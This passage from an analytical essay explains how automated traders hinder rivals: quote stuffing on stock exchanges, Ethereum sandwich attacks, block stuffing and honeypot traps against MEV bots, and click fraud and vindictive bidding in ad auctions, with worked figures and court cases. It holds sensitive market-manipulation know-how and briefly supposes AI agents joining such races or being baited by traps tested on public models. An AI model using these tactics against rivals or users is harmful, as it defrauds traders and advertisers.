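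A firm could also win by slowing its rivals. The usual winning margin is under 10 microseconds, so a very short delay would usually be enough. In a £2 race among five equally fast firms, delaying the other four would raise a firm's chance of winning from 20% to 100%, adding £1.60 to its expected winnings. If it could do this in all 537 of a single share's daily races, it would gain about £860 a day. Few firms could interfere that reliably, but interfering would cost far less than laying a cable.

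The racers are also few enough that a firm can know which rivals it has to beat. In London, six firms won 82% of the races and made 87% of the losing attempts. They were usually trying to trade against outdated quotes. They took 80% of the volume traded in races, while other participants had posted the quotes for 58% of that volume.

These programs are built for speed, and people decide what most of them do. *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (International Banker, 2026) describes trading algorithms as increasingly enabled by AI, but a language model takes far longer than 10 microseconds to produce an answer. An AI agent could write or adjust a racing program but couldn't run the race itself. It is more likely to compete directly on a slower service, such as a booking site, where rivals may finish seconds apart, so a delay would have to last seconds to be useful.

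### How a flood delays prices

Quote stuffing is sending and cancelling so many orders that other traders' systems slow down. It works because traders share equipment. An exchange reports every new order and cancellation to all subscribers to its data, and messages about many different shares travel along the same line. Each computer on the way can handle only so many messages at once, so it stores the rest in a buffer, a waiting area in its memory, and deals with them in turn.

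A hypothetical line can carry 1,000 messages per millisecond and normally carries 600. If a trader adds 900 per millisecond for ten milliseconds, the line receives 500 more per millisecond than it can carry, and 5,000 are waiting when the flood ends. A genuine price change that joins the queue at that point arrives five milliseconds late, a delay at least 500 times the typical winning margin in London. After the flood, the line has spare capacity for only 400 messages per millisecond, so the queue takes another 12.5 milliseconds to clear. Until it clears, anyone relying on the line sees old prices.

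In the United States, fast firms pay for direct feeds of share prices from each exchange. Many other investors use a public feed, which combines the prices from all the exchanges and takes longer. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) puts the delay on direct feeds at tens of microseconds and cites a measurement of 1,128 microseconds for the public feed in 2015 and 2016, though the public feed has since become faster. Gao and Mizrach (2017), in *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality*, estimated that adding a millisecond of delay to the public feed in the same period took about 80,000 extra messages across the whole market, but only 268 rapid cancellations for a share that was being flooded.

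The sender of a message flood gains only if the flood hurts other traders more than it hurts the sender. *Quote Stuffing* (Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness, 2016) describes two ways this could happen. In the first, other traders have to process the extra messages, which gives the sender an advantage. In the second, the flooded exchange falls behind other exchanges, and the sender trades on the difference between that exchange's old prices and the current prices elsewhere.

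The second method gives the sender's fastest rivals the same opportunity as the sender, rather than slowing them, if they use direct feeds. If six equally fast firms notice that an exchange has fallen behind, the one that caused the delay can expect only a sixth of the profit. This is the leakage that Konrad describes in lobbying, and it makes flooding the public feed less attractive. The gap between the feeds is still valuable. In 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, fined Citadel Securities $22.6 million over two algorithms that, as Gao and Mizrach explain, exploited price differences between the public feed and the direct ones. The case did not concern creating the gap.

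### What happens during a flood

Egginton and colleagues found bursts of intense quoting on every trading day of 2010. More than 74% of the shares and funds listed on US exchanges had at least one burst that year. During the bursts, orders became smaller and shorter-lived, trading cost more, and prices were more volatile.

Gao and Mizrach counted a flood only when a Nasdaq share had at least 500 rapid cancellations in a minute, and that number was at least 30 standard deviations above the share's average for the same minute of the day over the previous 22 days. They excluded any share that was in the news that day, the day before or the day after. Even so, they found 673 floods a day in 2008 and 917 in 2011, but only about 200 a day from 2013 to 2016.

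To measure the effects, they compared the minute after each flood began with the same minute on the previous day.

| Measure, in hundredths of a percent | Previous day | After a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best bid and best ask on Nasdaq (median) | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Price range within the minute on Nasdaq (90th percentile) | 43.0 | 111.4 |
| The same on the New York Stock Exchange (90th percentile) | 32.0 | 54.9 |
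| The same on Arca, another exchange (90th percentile) | 46.6 | 110.8 |

The effects also appeared on exchanges where no flood was being measured. Aggressive trading by high-frequency firms rose too, by an average of 420 shares for every 1,000 cancellations, as one would expect if somebody was profiting from the confusion. But the comparison can't show whether the cancellations or the effects came first. Volatile prices also cause cancellations, because market makers have to keep changing their quotes, and excluding stocks with news stories doesn't remove every reason for a price to move.

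Nasdaq divided shares among its servers alphabetically by ticker symbol. A 2014 study by Gai, Yao and Ye found that message traffic in shares on the same server tended to rise and fall together, even though having nearby ticker symbols gives two companies no business reason to attract orders at the same moment. The pattern would make sense if traders were flooding one share with messages to slow down another. *Know Thy Model* (2014), a critique of the study, objects that it counted all messages, including orders that led to trades, whereas quote stuffing consists of orders that don't. The objection weakens the result but doesn't explain why message traffic should follow the alphabetical groupings.

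### Deliberate or accidental

Eric Hunsader, the founder of the market data company Nanex, is the best-known advocate of the view that firms flood exchanges on purpose. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, Nanex examined the day's quotes and found as many as 5,000 in one second for a single share, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Did a denial-of-service attack cause the stock-market "flash crash?"*. It also published charts comparing the number of quotes from the New York Stock Exchange with the delay in the exchange's public prices on a day that July, and reported a correlation. Hunsader's explanation, according to Benefits Canada, was that some firms were slowing the exchange down to profit from price differences on smaller ones.

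For more than five minutes during the crash, public quotes for 1,665 shares on the New York Stock Exchange were at least 5 to 20 seconds late, while its private feeds were late by an average of 0.008 seconds. But the SEC and the CFTC concluded in their report later that year that deliberate floods had played no part in the crash. According to ForexLive's (2010) summary of their findings, most of the firms that normally stood ready to buy used private feeds, so late public prices couldn't have misled them directly. Prices fell because those firms withdrew their orders. The regulators did accept that the delays might have made traders doubt the data and pull back. The exchange had also been upgrading its data systems that day, which may explain some of the delay.

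The regulators' reasoning about the crash is persuasive, but it doesn't settle the more important question here, which is whether firms were flooding exchanges for profit on ordinary days. A firm wouldn't have to crash the market to make a few hundred pounds from a five-millisecond delay.

Accidents can also produce floods. Egginton and colleagues point out that two algorithms may respond to each other's quotes in a loop, each new order prompting another, until thousands have gone out without anyone intending it. And normal market making already requires an enormous number of messages. Khomyn and Putniņš (2021), in *Algos gone wild*, built a model to estimate how many it should produce in US shares. On a single exchange, a market maker sends

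2(u + m)/m

messages per trade, where u is the number of times per minute that new information makes it change its quotes and m the number of trades per minute. The 2 is there because it updates both its buying and its selling price. With 20 changes and one trade a minute, it sends 42 messages per trade. If it copies its quotes to ten exchanges, the number that the average US share traded on by 2018, it sends about 420.

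In 2018, actual message rates were higher than the model predicts for honest market making in 17% of the observations. That is too many to ignore, but a rate above the prediction is only a reason to investigate. Since traders can post orders anonymously on Nasdaq, outsiders can't easily check whether the firm that sends a flood also profits from it. The evidence that floods delay prices is therefore much better than the evidence that anyone sends them to do so.

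### Fees, speed bumps and batch auctions

Some exchanges have tried a version of the cancellation fee suggested against spoofing, charging traders who send many messages for each trade they make, with disappointing results. Friedrich and Payne found in 2015 that after the Italian stock exchange introduced such a fee, fewer shares were on offer and the market recovered more slowly from large trades, although the gap between buying and selling prices hardly changed. In Oslo, Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard found in 2018 that a similar fee made little difference to market quality. Khomyn and Putniņš attribute Oslo's better result to the incentives for market makers introduced alongside the fee. They also warn that a uniform fee falls hardest on rarely traded shares, which need more messages per trade and already have few market makers.

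Some exchanges add a short delay, called a speed bump, to incoming messages. If every message waits equally long, the fastest firm still wins. The delay protects market makers only if their cancellations or automatic price updates can skip it. *High Frequency Trading* (2019), a research bibliography, summarises a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of one speed bump. After the exchange introduced it, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, more shares were on offer and traders cancelled fewer orders for each trade. These results are encouraging, but they come from one study of one design.

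Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a bigger change, frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price, instead of processing each message on arrival. Being 10 microseconds faster would then help only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before the deadline, which would happen about once in 10,000 times. The market maker in the earlier example would usually have time to cancel. Even if it didn't, the four firms that wanted its shares would have to outbid each other, raising the price to about £10.01. The market maker would lose almost nothing, so the firms would have almost no profit to race for.

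The 17% saving is Aquilina and colleagues' estimate of what such a design could achieve, not a measurement from an exchange that adopted it. The main US stock exchanges showed little interest in the idea. When two smaller competitors, IEX and the Chicago Stock Exchange, proposed other ways to protect slower traders, the large exchanges fought the proposals. The large exchanges have a financial reason to favor the race because they sell the direct feeds and the space for computers that firms need to compete in it.

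Batch auctions would also make floods less useful. Under continuous trading, a five-millisecond delay is long enough to decide almost any race. With an auction every tenth of a second, the same delay would make rivals miss the deadline only if the news came in the last five milliseconds before an auction, or about 5% of the time. Even then, the flood would have to delay every rival, because a single competing bidder would push the price up to what the shares are worth.

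## Ethereum trading bots that trap one another

Ethereum, the second most popular blockchain, already handles trades in batches. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and Ethereum adds a batch of new transactions, called a block, every 12 seconds. A batch auction gives everyone the same price, but Ethereum executes the trades in a block one after another, in an order chosen by whoever assembles the block. A trader can therefore pay to go ahead of its rivals instead of racing them.

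Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from choosing which transactions go in a block and in what order. Traders called searchers use scripted bots to look for it. Some of these bots have lost millions of dollars to traps that people designed to exploit the bots' behavior.

### A sandwich, trade by trade

A trade sent to Ethereum normally waits in a public pool of pending transactions, where anyone can read it before it executes. A trading bot that spots a large purchase there can buy first, let the purchase push the price up and then sell.

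Many of these trades take place at automated exchanges. Such an exchange holds a stock of two currencies and sets the price by a formula, commonly by keeping the product of the two amounts constant, so that every purchase makes the next one dearer. Suppose an exchange holds 100 ether, Ethereum's own currency, and $200,000 in tokens worth a dollar each. One ether then costs about $2,000, and a user who spends $10,000 would normally receive 4.76 ether. Instead, a searcher gets three trades into the block in this order:

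| Trade | Pays | Receives | Exchange holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher buys | $10,000 | 4.76 ether | 95.24 ether, $210,000 |
| User buys | $10,000 | 4.33 ether | 90.91 ether, $220,000 |
| Searcher sells | 4.76 ether | $10,950 | 95.67 ether, $209,050 |

The searcher makes $950 before fees, and the user gets 9% less ether. Traders call this a sandwich. Users can protect themselves by setting the worst price they will accept. If this user had refused to lose more than 1%, the searcher could have made only about $105.

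Arbitrage bots are more useful. They buy a token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2025) points out that this keeps prices in line across exchanges.

A searcher's rivals are other searchers, who often find the same opportunity when only one of them can take it. The user who loses money in a sandwich attack isn't competing with the searcher.

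### From fee wars to sealed bids

*Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) describes this competition as a winner-take-all auction. Each searcher offers part of its expected profit to the block's producers, and the highest bidder pays what it offered and gets the opportunity. If five searchers see the $950 sandwich, most of the $950 will probably go to the block's producers.

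In 2019 and 2020 this auction took place in public. Miners, who assembled the blocks then, usually gave the best places to the transactions with the highest fees. A bot could see a rival's offer in the pool and resubmit its own trade with a higher fee, and the rival could then do the same. *SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), a history of MEV research, describes how Daian and colleagues documented these "priority gas auctions". Gas is the unit in which Ethereum measures the work of executing a transaction. Losing bids often entered blocks too, where they failed but still took up space and cost their senders a fee. Ordinary users then had to pay more to get their own transactions through. Like the crowding in online job applications, this harm was a side effect of trying to win.

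Private bidding removed much of this waste. From 2021, searchers could send sealed offers through Flashbots, a research organisation. In 2022, miners were replaced by validators, who put down a deposit for the right to propose blocks. Most validators now use Flashbots' free software, MEV-Boost. Specialised builders assemble the searchers' offers into complete blocks and bid to have them proposed. An intermediary called a relay passes these bids to the validator whose turn it is, and the validator takes the highest. A losing offer no longer has to go into the block, and rivals can't see it. Sarenche and Liu note that searchers on some faster blockchains still compete by sending large numbers of speculative transactions.

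Competition still removes most of the profit when many searchers see the same trade. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) compares sandwiches on private trades that became readable when the network discarded the blocks containing them for arriving too late. Some of these trades later appeared in the public pool as well, where many bots could see them, and sandwiching them left a median profit of one cent after fees. The median was $37.31 for trades visible only in the discarded block, which fewer bots were watching. The comparison covers 1,178 sandwiches, less than half of those found on such trades, so the exact figures may be off. But the gap is so wide that a searcher clearly has a lot to gain from keeping its rivals away.

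### Filling blocks to delay rivals

Ethereum block space is limited, so a bot can delay its rivals by filling a block with its own transactions, which makes everyone else wait at least 12 seconds for the next one. Torres and colleagues, whose work Mancino and Sevim summarise, studied more than 11 million Ethereum blocks and found that bots did this systematically. They put the profits from front-running at $18.41 million, a figure that also includes other methods, such as sandwich attacks.

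Block stuffing, like quote stuffing, delays every rival at once. It costs more, because Ethereum charges for every transaction in a block and the stuffer has to outbid everyone else for all of the space. Since 2021 the network has also raised its minimum fee by 12.5% after each completely full block. At that rate, filling ten blocks in a row costs about 18 times as much as filling one. In the payoff test, c is high and climbs quickly, so stuffing makes sense only when a large prize depends on a short delay, as when a sale is about to close.

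Filling Ethereum blocks to delay rivals is easier to investigate than an anonymous flood on Nasdaq, because anyone can see which account filled a block and what that account did next. The evidence that bots deliberately delay rivals is therefore better for Ethereum than for stock exchanges, although Torres and colleagues' work dates from before sealed bidding became normal.

### Seven bots with one owner

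Many users now send their trades straight to the builders to keep them out of the public pool. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 sandwiches on such protected trades on Ethereum over the three years to June 2026. Seven bots carried them out, but hardly ever at the same time. When one stopped, another usually took over within a week. The researchers concluded from similarities in the bots' code and setup that one entity ran all seven.

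The protected trades probably leaked through services that show private trades to searchers, who bid for the right to trade immediately afterwards and share the proceeds with the user. About 63% of the victims' trades appeared in data from at least one such service. Two services hid different details of the same trades, so a searcher that subscribed to both could learn more than either revealed alone. Heimbach and colleagues consider this route plausible, but they couldn't observe where the bots got their information.

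The owner earned $622,358 from these sandwiches and kept $254,566 after fees, which isn't much for three years. The finding matters more for counting competitors. Konrad's argument that sabotage is less profitable in a crowded market depends on the number of separate owners, and here seven apparent rivals had the same owner. The results were very different on Solana, another blockchain, where the same methods found 8,631 bots and 28 million sandwiches. On Tron, which handles transactions first come, first served to prevent front-running, 12 bots still made 38,567 sandwiches, apparently by winning latency races.

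### Why a bot can't hide its habits

Trading firms on a stock exchange can keep their programs secret from one another, but a searcher has more trouble because part of its bot is usually a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. The contract holds the bot's money and carries out its trades. Anyone can download it and look up every transaction it has taken part in.

Owners usually withhold the readable version of their bots' code, and some also scramble the compiled version. Yang and colleagues found scrambled code in six of the ten busiest bots they examined, and built a tool that unscrambles it and uses a bot's past transactions to search for weaknesses. They argue that scrambling can make a bot less safe because it also stops the usual tools from finding mistakes.

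A rival can therefore predict fairly well how a bot will respond to a certain kind of opportunity, and then create that opportunity as bait.

### The trap for JaredFromSubway

The bot JaredFromSubway has sandwiched Ethereum users since early 2023. Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, a security company's account of the attack on the bot, attributes about 70% of all sandwiches on Ethereum to it. The bot targeted even tiny trades. In May 2026 it committed more than $1.14 million to front-run a trade worth a few dollars by Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026).

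To trade a token on Ethereum, a bot usually has to give another program permission to take a certain amount of it. The permission lasts until that program uses it up or the bot cancels it. The attacker created 66 fake versions of well-known tokens and exchanges to trade them on, then set the prices so that trades would be profitable for the bot. The bot did make money at first. In one early trade it put in about 0.602 ether and got back 0.603, a gain of roughly $2. With each trade, it gave the attacker's programs permission to spend its genuine tokens.

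The permissions then grew from 0.007 ether to about 92 ether each, and the bot granted 423 of them in 42 transactions. In the small trials the attacker's programs used up their permissions during the trade, as an honest exchange would, but in the large trades they left the permissions open and the bot didn't check. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* reports that the baiting lasted 97 blocks, or about 20 minutes, though the attacker had spent weeks preparing. On 20 June a single transaction used all the open permissions and took 1,475 ether and $4.9 million in dollar tokens.

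The security firm Blockaid valued the loss at about $7.5 million, as did CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*. Another security firm, BlockSec, gives $15 million across several accounts, but that number may come from a social media account that The Block considers a likely impersonator of the bot's operator. The real operator sent the attacker a message that began "Well played" and asked for about half of the money back.

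The attack easily passes the payoff test. The attacker spent some weeks on the work, paid the fees and gave up the small profits it let the bot make. In return it got everything the bot had given it permission to take, which was worth far more than any single sandwich. It didn't have to share the gain with the bot's other rivals, because the money went straight from the victim to the attacker. Nobody knows who the attacker was, so it may not have been a rival searcher. This kind of trap can work without a fixed prize, as long as the target bot has money and can be lured.

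Blockaid argues that any automated trader that gives permissions to unfamiliar programs runs the same risk. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells software that blocks such permissions, but the claim seems right. An AI agent might do better than a scripted bot because it could flag a famous token that has a new, unknown issuer. But if the agent ran on a widely available model, an attacker could test versions of the trap on the same model until one worked.

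### Twelve seconds in April 2023

In the larger case, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from searchers' bots in April 2023, within the 12 seconds of a single block.

The brothers ran a validator. When its turn came to propose a block, they submitted eight bait trades that looked like good targets for a sandwich. The bots responded by submitting purchases and sales to go around each one. Normally this is safe for the bots, because the relay hides a block's contents until the validator has committed to the block by signing a summary of it. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains that the brothers' validator signed a summary with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents. The brothers then built a different block in which, DL News reports, they had switched a bait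 purchase to a sale.

In the earlier example, the searcher spends $10,000 on 4.76 ether because it expects the user's purchase to raise the price. If the user sells 4.76 ether instead, the searcher gets back only $9,091. For tokens that hardly anyone trades, the loss can be almost total. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

Prosecutors charged the brothers in 2024 with wire fraud and related offences. A jury heard the case for three weeks in 2025 and deliberated for three days without reaching a verdict, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them.

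Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, which is roughly a false statement that could affect someone's decision. Clarke found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked them. That missing check made the trap possible, and it was also why the brothers were cleared. Prosecutors had also argued that the bait trades were deceptive. The defence replied that a pending trade is not a promise about the order in which trades will execute, and Clarke found no misrepresentation there either.

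Judge Clarke described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she noted the brothers' trades didn't take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. In a futures market, prosecutors could rely on the ban on spoofing, which specifically covers orders placed as bait.

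Toon's *Code is Law* (2026) reports that Clarke compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who borrowed heavily from the crypto platform Mango Markets after driving up the price of its token. In 2025, a court overturned Eisenberg's wire fraud conviction. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that one reason was that the platform had no rules against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay a loan, so Eisenberg had made no false statements to it.

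Clarke ruled only that the evidence at this trial couldn't support these charges. She wrote that the question before her was not whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". Prosecutors could try a different charge against the next searcher or validator, and other courts don't have to follow her. The brothers also spent two and a half years under indictment, which is a burden even without a conviction. Still, the expected penalty for tricking a bot on Ethereum, qF in the payoff test, now looks much lower than it did in 2024.

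### How common the traps are

Searchers may rob each other less often than two large losses suggest. Yang and colleagues examined 6,554 bots with unpublished code and found weaknesses in 1,046 of them, about one in six. For 394 bots, they built a working attack on a private copy of the blockchain. If attackers had struck each of these bots when it held the most money, the losses would have totaled $10.6 million, compared with only $566,000 at June 2025 balances.

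The researchers then searched almost 66 million transactions from January 2021 to May 2025 for real attacks. They found 104, which hit 36 bots and cost their owners $2.76 million. Only three were already publicly known. The average loss was about $27,000 and the largest was $636,000. The bait was a fake token in 101 attacks and a fake exchange in the other three. When searchers began to check tokens more carefully, one attacker switched to genuine tokens and hid the trap in the address where the searcher had to send the user's share of the profit.

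The true total must be higher, because Yang and colleagues looked for only one pattern of attack. The Peraire-Bueno brothers alone took nine times as much as all 104 attacks together. Losses from traps therefore seem to consist of many small events and a few far larger ones, so a searcher who looked only at an ordinary year would underestimate the danger.

### Do the traps protect ordinary users?

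Many Ethereum users were delighted by the attack on JaredFromSubway. One called the attacker "our Robin Hood in a White Hat", and others who said the bot had sandwiched them asked for their money back. Sandwiches cost traders around $60 million a year, according to an estimate reported in *Sandwich-Bot Slayer* (Oramas, 2026), and these users argue that anything that makes sandwiching riskier should make it rarer.

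The risk is large enough that searchers have to take it into account. The 104 attacks and the two big ones add up to about $35 million over five and a half years, or $6.4 million a year. That is roughly a tenth of what sandwiching is estimated to cost users, and the real proportion may be higher because the count of attacks is incomplete.

The traps did little for the people the bots had harmed. The attacker in the JaredFromSubway case sent 1,000 ether through a service that hides where money comes from. Emptying one bot also doesn't remove the opportunity, because the same badly protected trade is still in the pool and the next searcher can sandwich it. The $25 million loss in 2023 was far larger than the one in 2026, yet JaredFromSubway kept sandwiching trades for another three years.

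The traps also catch useful bots. The bait for JaredFromSubway looked like an arbitrage opportunity, the kind of trade that keeps a token's price consistent across markets. Bots can defend themselves by trading only tokens on an approved list and cancelling leftover permissions, as BlockSec recommends. If every arbitrage bot did so, new tokens would probably have less accurate prices until they were listed. Established searchers, who have the resources to vet more tokens, would gain an advantage over newcomers.

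The brothers' method had a more serious side effect because it abused the sealed-bid system. Searchers send their trades privately, trusting that nobody will open the block early and rearrange it. If they lost that trust, some would go back to bidding in public, with the failed transactions and high fees of 2019 and 2020, and ordinary users would pay part of the cost. Users are better off setting a strict price limit, even though some of their trades will then fail when the price moves by itself.

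## Click fraud and budget draining in ad auctions

Advertisers bid for a place on a page of search results much as searchers on Ethereum bid for a place in a block. Each search starts a new auction. Advertisers tell the search engine in advance which search terms they want their ads to appear beside, the most they will pay for a click, and their budget for a day or some other period. They pay only when somebody clicks. Once clicks have used up an advertiser's budget, its ad stops appearing until the next period.

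An advertiser can therefore remove a rival from the auction by clicking on the rival's ads until the budget runs out. *Click Fraud*, a 2009 paper by Wilbur and Zhu, calls this competitive click fraud and distinguishes it from clicks by website owners, who earn a share of the fee for each click on an ad on their site. Only the competitive kind is interference, because a website owner profits even if no advertiser is worse off relative to its rivals. In a 2006 survey of search advertising agencies cited in the paper, 42% said they had been victims of click fraud. Of these, 78% reported clicks by website owners and 53% reported clicks by competitors.

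Software has placed bids in these auctions for more than twenty years. In 2002 and 2003, winners on Overture, an early ad marketplace, generally paid what they bid. Edelman and Ostrovsky, in *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, explain why this was unstable. If a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another, they outbid each other by a cent at a time until the first advertiser drops to the minimum bid. The second then drops to just above the minimum, and the bidding starts again. Yahoo and Google later switched to charging each winner the next-highest bid. Today many advertisers give the platform a goal, such as a target cost per sale, and the platform's learning algorithm sets the bid for each auction.

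### What fifty clicks can save

Suppose a page has two ad slots and three advertisers bid $6, $5 and $2 a click. Each winner pays the next-highest bid, so the first advertiser pays $5 a click and the second pays $2. If the second has a budget of $100, 50 fake clicks will exhaust it.

| Advertiser | Bid | With everyone bidding | After the second runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $6 | Top slot at $5 a click | Top slot at $2 a click |
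| Second | $5 | Lower slot at $2 a click | No slot |
| Third | $2 | No slot | Lower slot at the minimum price |

If the first advertiser then gets 40 real clicks and saves $3 on each, it saves $120 in total. Under the payoff test, draining is worthwhile if each of the 50 fake clicks costs less than $2.40, including the expected penalty. If the platform filters out 90% of fake clicks before charging for them, the first advertiser needs 500, and each has to cost less than 24 cents. A person clicking every ten seconds would take about 83 minutes to make them. A program would be cheaper, but its clicks might follow a more regular pattern that is easier to filter out.

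Part of the gain from the first advertiser's clicking goes to the third, which gets a slot it couldn't otherwise afford. If the third had done the clicking instead, the first would still have saved its $120. Each would rather leave the clicking to the other, which is Konrad's sharing problem in a market with only three bidders.

The saving also depends on the next-highest bid. If a fourth advertiser bids $4.90, removing the second lowers the first's price by only ten cents, and the saving on 40 clicks falls from $120 to $4. Budget draining should therefore be most profitable where a few advertisers bid far more than everyone else. High prices also make it easier, because fewer clicks exhaust a budget. Wilbur and Zhu cite research in which a click on an ad for "mesothelioma attorney" cost $35 on average and up to $80 in some regions.

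A lower bidder can gain by draining the budget of the advertiser above it. Wilbur and Zhu doubt that firms click on a rival's ads merely to raise its costs, since clicking is costly and raising a rival's costs earns nothing by itself. They find it more convincing that the clicker wants the rival's position. If the second advertiser in the example drained the first advertiser's budget, it would move to the top slot and still pay $2 a click.

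### When a bigger budget is a defence

Wilbur and Zhu's model has two advertisers and one slot. The higher bidder wins, pays the other's bid and decides how many clicks it will pay for. If n clicks come from customers and r are fake clicks from website owners, and both advertisers know r, each lowers its bid by a fraction

r/(n + r)

An advertiser that would bid $5 per click if every click were real bids $4 if 20 of every 100 are fake. Its 100 clicks then cost at most $400, the same as 80 real clicks at $5. The search engine's revenue doesn't change either. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, seems to have had something like this in mind in 2006 when he said "there is a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". Google paid $90 million that year to settle a lawsuit over click fraud.

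Predictable website fraud also makes draining pointless in the model. The winner earns more from staying in the slot than it pays, so it sets a budget large enough to cover any clicks its rival might make. The rival expects this and doesn't try to drain it. Draining can therefore succeed only against an advertiser that can't or won't raise its budget.

Uncertainty about fake clicks gives an advertiser a good reason not to set a larger budget. Suppose it gets 40 real clicks a day at $2 each, plus fake clicks from websites, usually 10 but occasionally 60. A budget of $100 covers a normal day and limits the loss on a bad one, but any clicks a rival adds will then push out later ones, most of them real. A budget of $200 would absorb 50 clicks from the rival on a normal day, but a bad day would cost twice as much. Wilbur and Zhu show that fraud by websites and fraud by rivals can together put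 an advertiser in this position, and that draining its budget may then be profitable. A small firm is more exposed than the model suggests, because it may not have the extra $100.

Search engines collect the fee for every fake click they miss, so advertisers have long suspected them of not trying hard to catch them. In Wilbur and Zhu's model, the suspicion is justified only in some auctions. When the bidders are closely matched, uncertainty about website fraud makes them cut their budgets, and the search engine loses money. When one bidder values the slot far more than the others, as a company might for searches of its own brand name, it keeps paying and the search engine gains. Wilbur and Zhu suggest that a neutral third party should audit the filters. Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008) present a more optimistic model in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, in which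 better filtering benefits search engines as well as advertisers and website owners, so the engines have a reason to invest in it.

On draining, the example supports the optimists. If the second advertiser would have had 20 real clicks, the search engine earns $240 on a day without fake clicks. If fake clicks exhaust that advertiser's budget first thing in the morning, the search engine collects $100 from it but only $80 from the first advertiser. Removing a bidder lowers the price for those who remain, so the search engine loses $60, less whatever small amount the third advertiser pays.

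### Raising a rival's price with a bid

An advertiser can also exhaust a rival's budget without fake clicks. In the example, the first advertiser pays the second's bid for each click, while the second pays $2 whether it bids $5 or $5.99. By raising its bid to $5.99, the second adds 99 cents to the first's cost per click at no immediate cost to itself. If the first has a $300 budget, the money runs out after 50 clicks instead of 60, and the second takes over the top slot at $2 per click.

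Zhou and Lukose (2006) studied this tactic, which directly raises a rival's costs, in *Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions*. They noted that the auction rules of the time allowed it, and that a bidding program called GoToast included a rule for it named "Gap Jammer". The owner of a scripted bot like this had to switch the rule on, but the bot could then follow a rival's bid all day.

The tactic is risky because the victim can respond by lowering its own bid. If the first advertiser drops to $5.98, the second moves into the top slot and pays $5.98 for clicks that may be worth only $5 to it. Zhou and Lukose give an example with two bidders who value a click at $1.00 and 50 cents. At the start, the top bidder pays 50 cents. The other raises its bid to 99 cents, and they then take turns undercutting each other until the bids settle at 56 and 55 cents. The top bidder ends up paying 55 cents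 a click, five cents more than at the start. With three bidders all trying to hurt each other, there may be no stable set of bids.

To test whether advertisers bid vindictively, Zhou and Lukose collected Overture's bids on 55 search terms related to "inkjet". Among the seven highest bids for each term, about 40% of neighbouring pairs were equal or a cent apart. They argue that such small gaps would be rare if nobody were bidding vindictively. But an advertiser that only wants to outrank a competitor also has reason to bid a cent more, and Zhou and Lukose had no record of which bid came first. The data show that advertisers, or their bots, were watching each other closely, but not that they were bidding vindictively.

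Some bidders may want to hurt a rival even when no budget is about to run out. In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham model bidders who care about both their own profit and their competitors' losses. They give two possible reasons for this, inborn spite and closed markets, where a competitor's loss today is likely to become one's own gain later. A profit-seeking program could behave this way without any feelings about its rivals.

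In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a losing bid can raise the winner's price. This gives a spiteful bidder a reason to bid more than the item is worth to it. A losing bid doesn't have this effect in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids. Brandt and colleagues find that sellers earn more from second-price auctions than from first-price ones when bidders are at all spiteful but still care about their own profit. A platform therefore has less financial reason to stop spiteful bidding than to stop fake clicks that drain advertisers' budgets. Unlike in Konrad's result on lobbying, the best spiteful bid in a second-price auction doesn't depend on the number of bidders.

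### Taking a rival to court

WickFire and TriMax, two American firms that placed search ads for online shops, accused each other of both tactics. According to the trial judge's order in *WickFire, LLC v. TriMax Media, Inc* (Justia), the jury heard evidence that TriMax's side had clicked on WickFire's ads for 12 to 14 hours a day for months. The clicks totaled 4,080, or fewer than 70 a day even if they all came within two months. In 2017 the jury awarded WickFire $2.318 million. Most of this was for fake ads that appeared to come from WickFire, and $334,000 was for a six-month delay to a coupon website, which WickFire blamed on the clicking.

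The appeals court overturned the award in *WickFire, L.L.C. v. Woodruff* (Owen, 2021). It found that WickFire hadn't shown that TriMax's conduct caused anyone to break a contract, and that WickFire's expert hadn't explained how he arrived at $334,000. Owen, who wrote the opinion, added that the court was not endorsing what TriMax had done. In March 2022 the trial court entered a final judgment that gave WickFire nothing, according to TriMax's own press release, *District Court Closes the Door Permanently on Wickfire's Meritless Claims* (PRLog, 2022).

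TriMax had complained in return that WickFire placed very high bids just below its ads, which drove up what TriMax paid until its budget ran out, and then took the space cheaply. WickFire argued that this was legitimate competition because TriMax set its own bids and never paid more than it had offered. The jury found that WickFire had intentionally interfered with TriMax's contracts but had a "colorable right", or plausible legal claim, to do so. The appeals court saw no indication that the bidding was illegal. The verdict gives victims little encouragement to sue, but it doesn't settle whether vindictive bidding is lawful, because the jury may have been thinking of a separate accusation about kickbacks.

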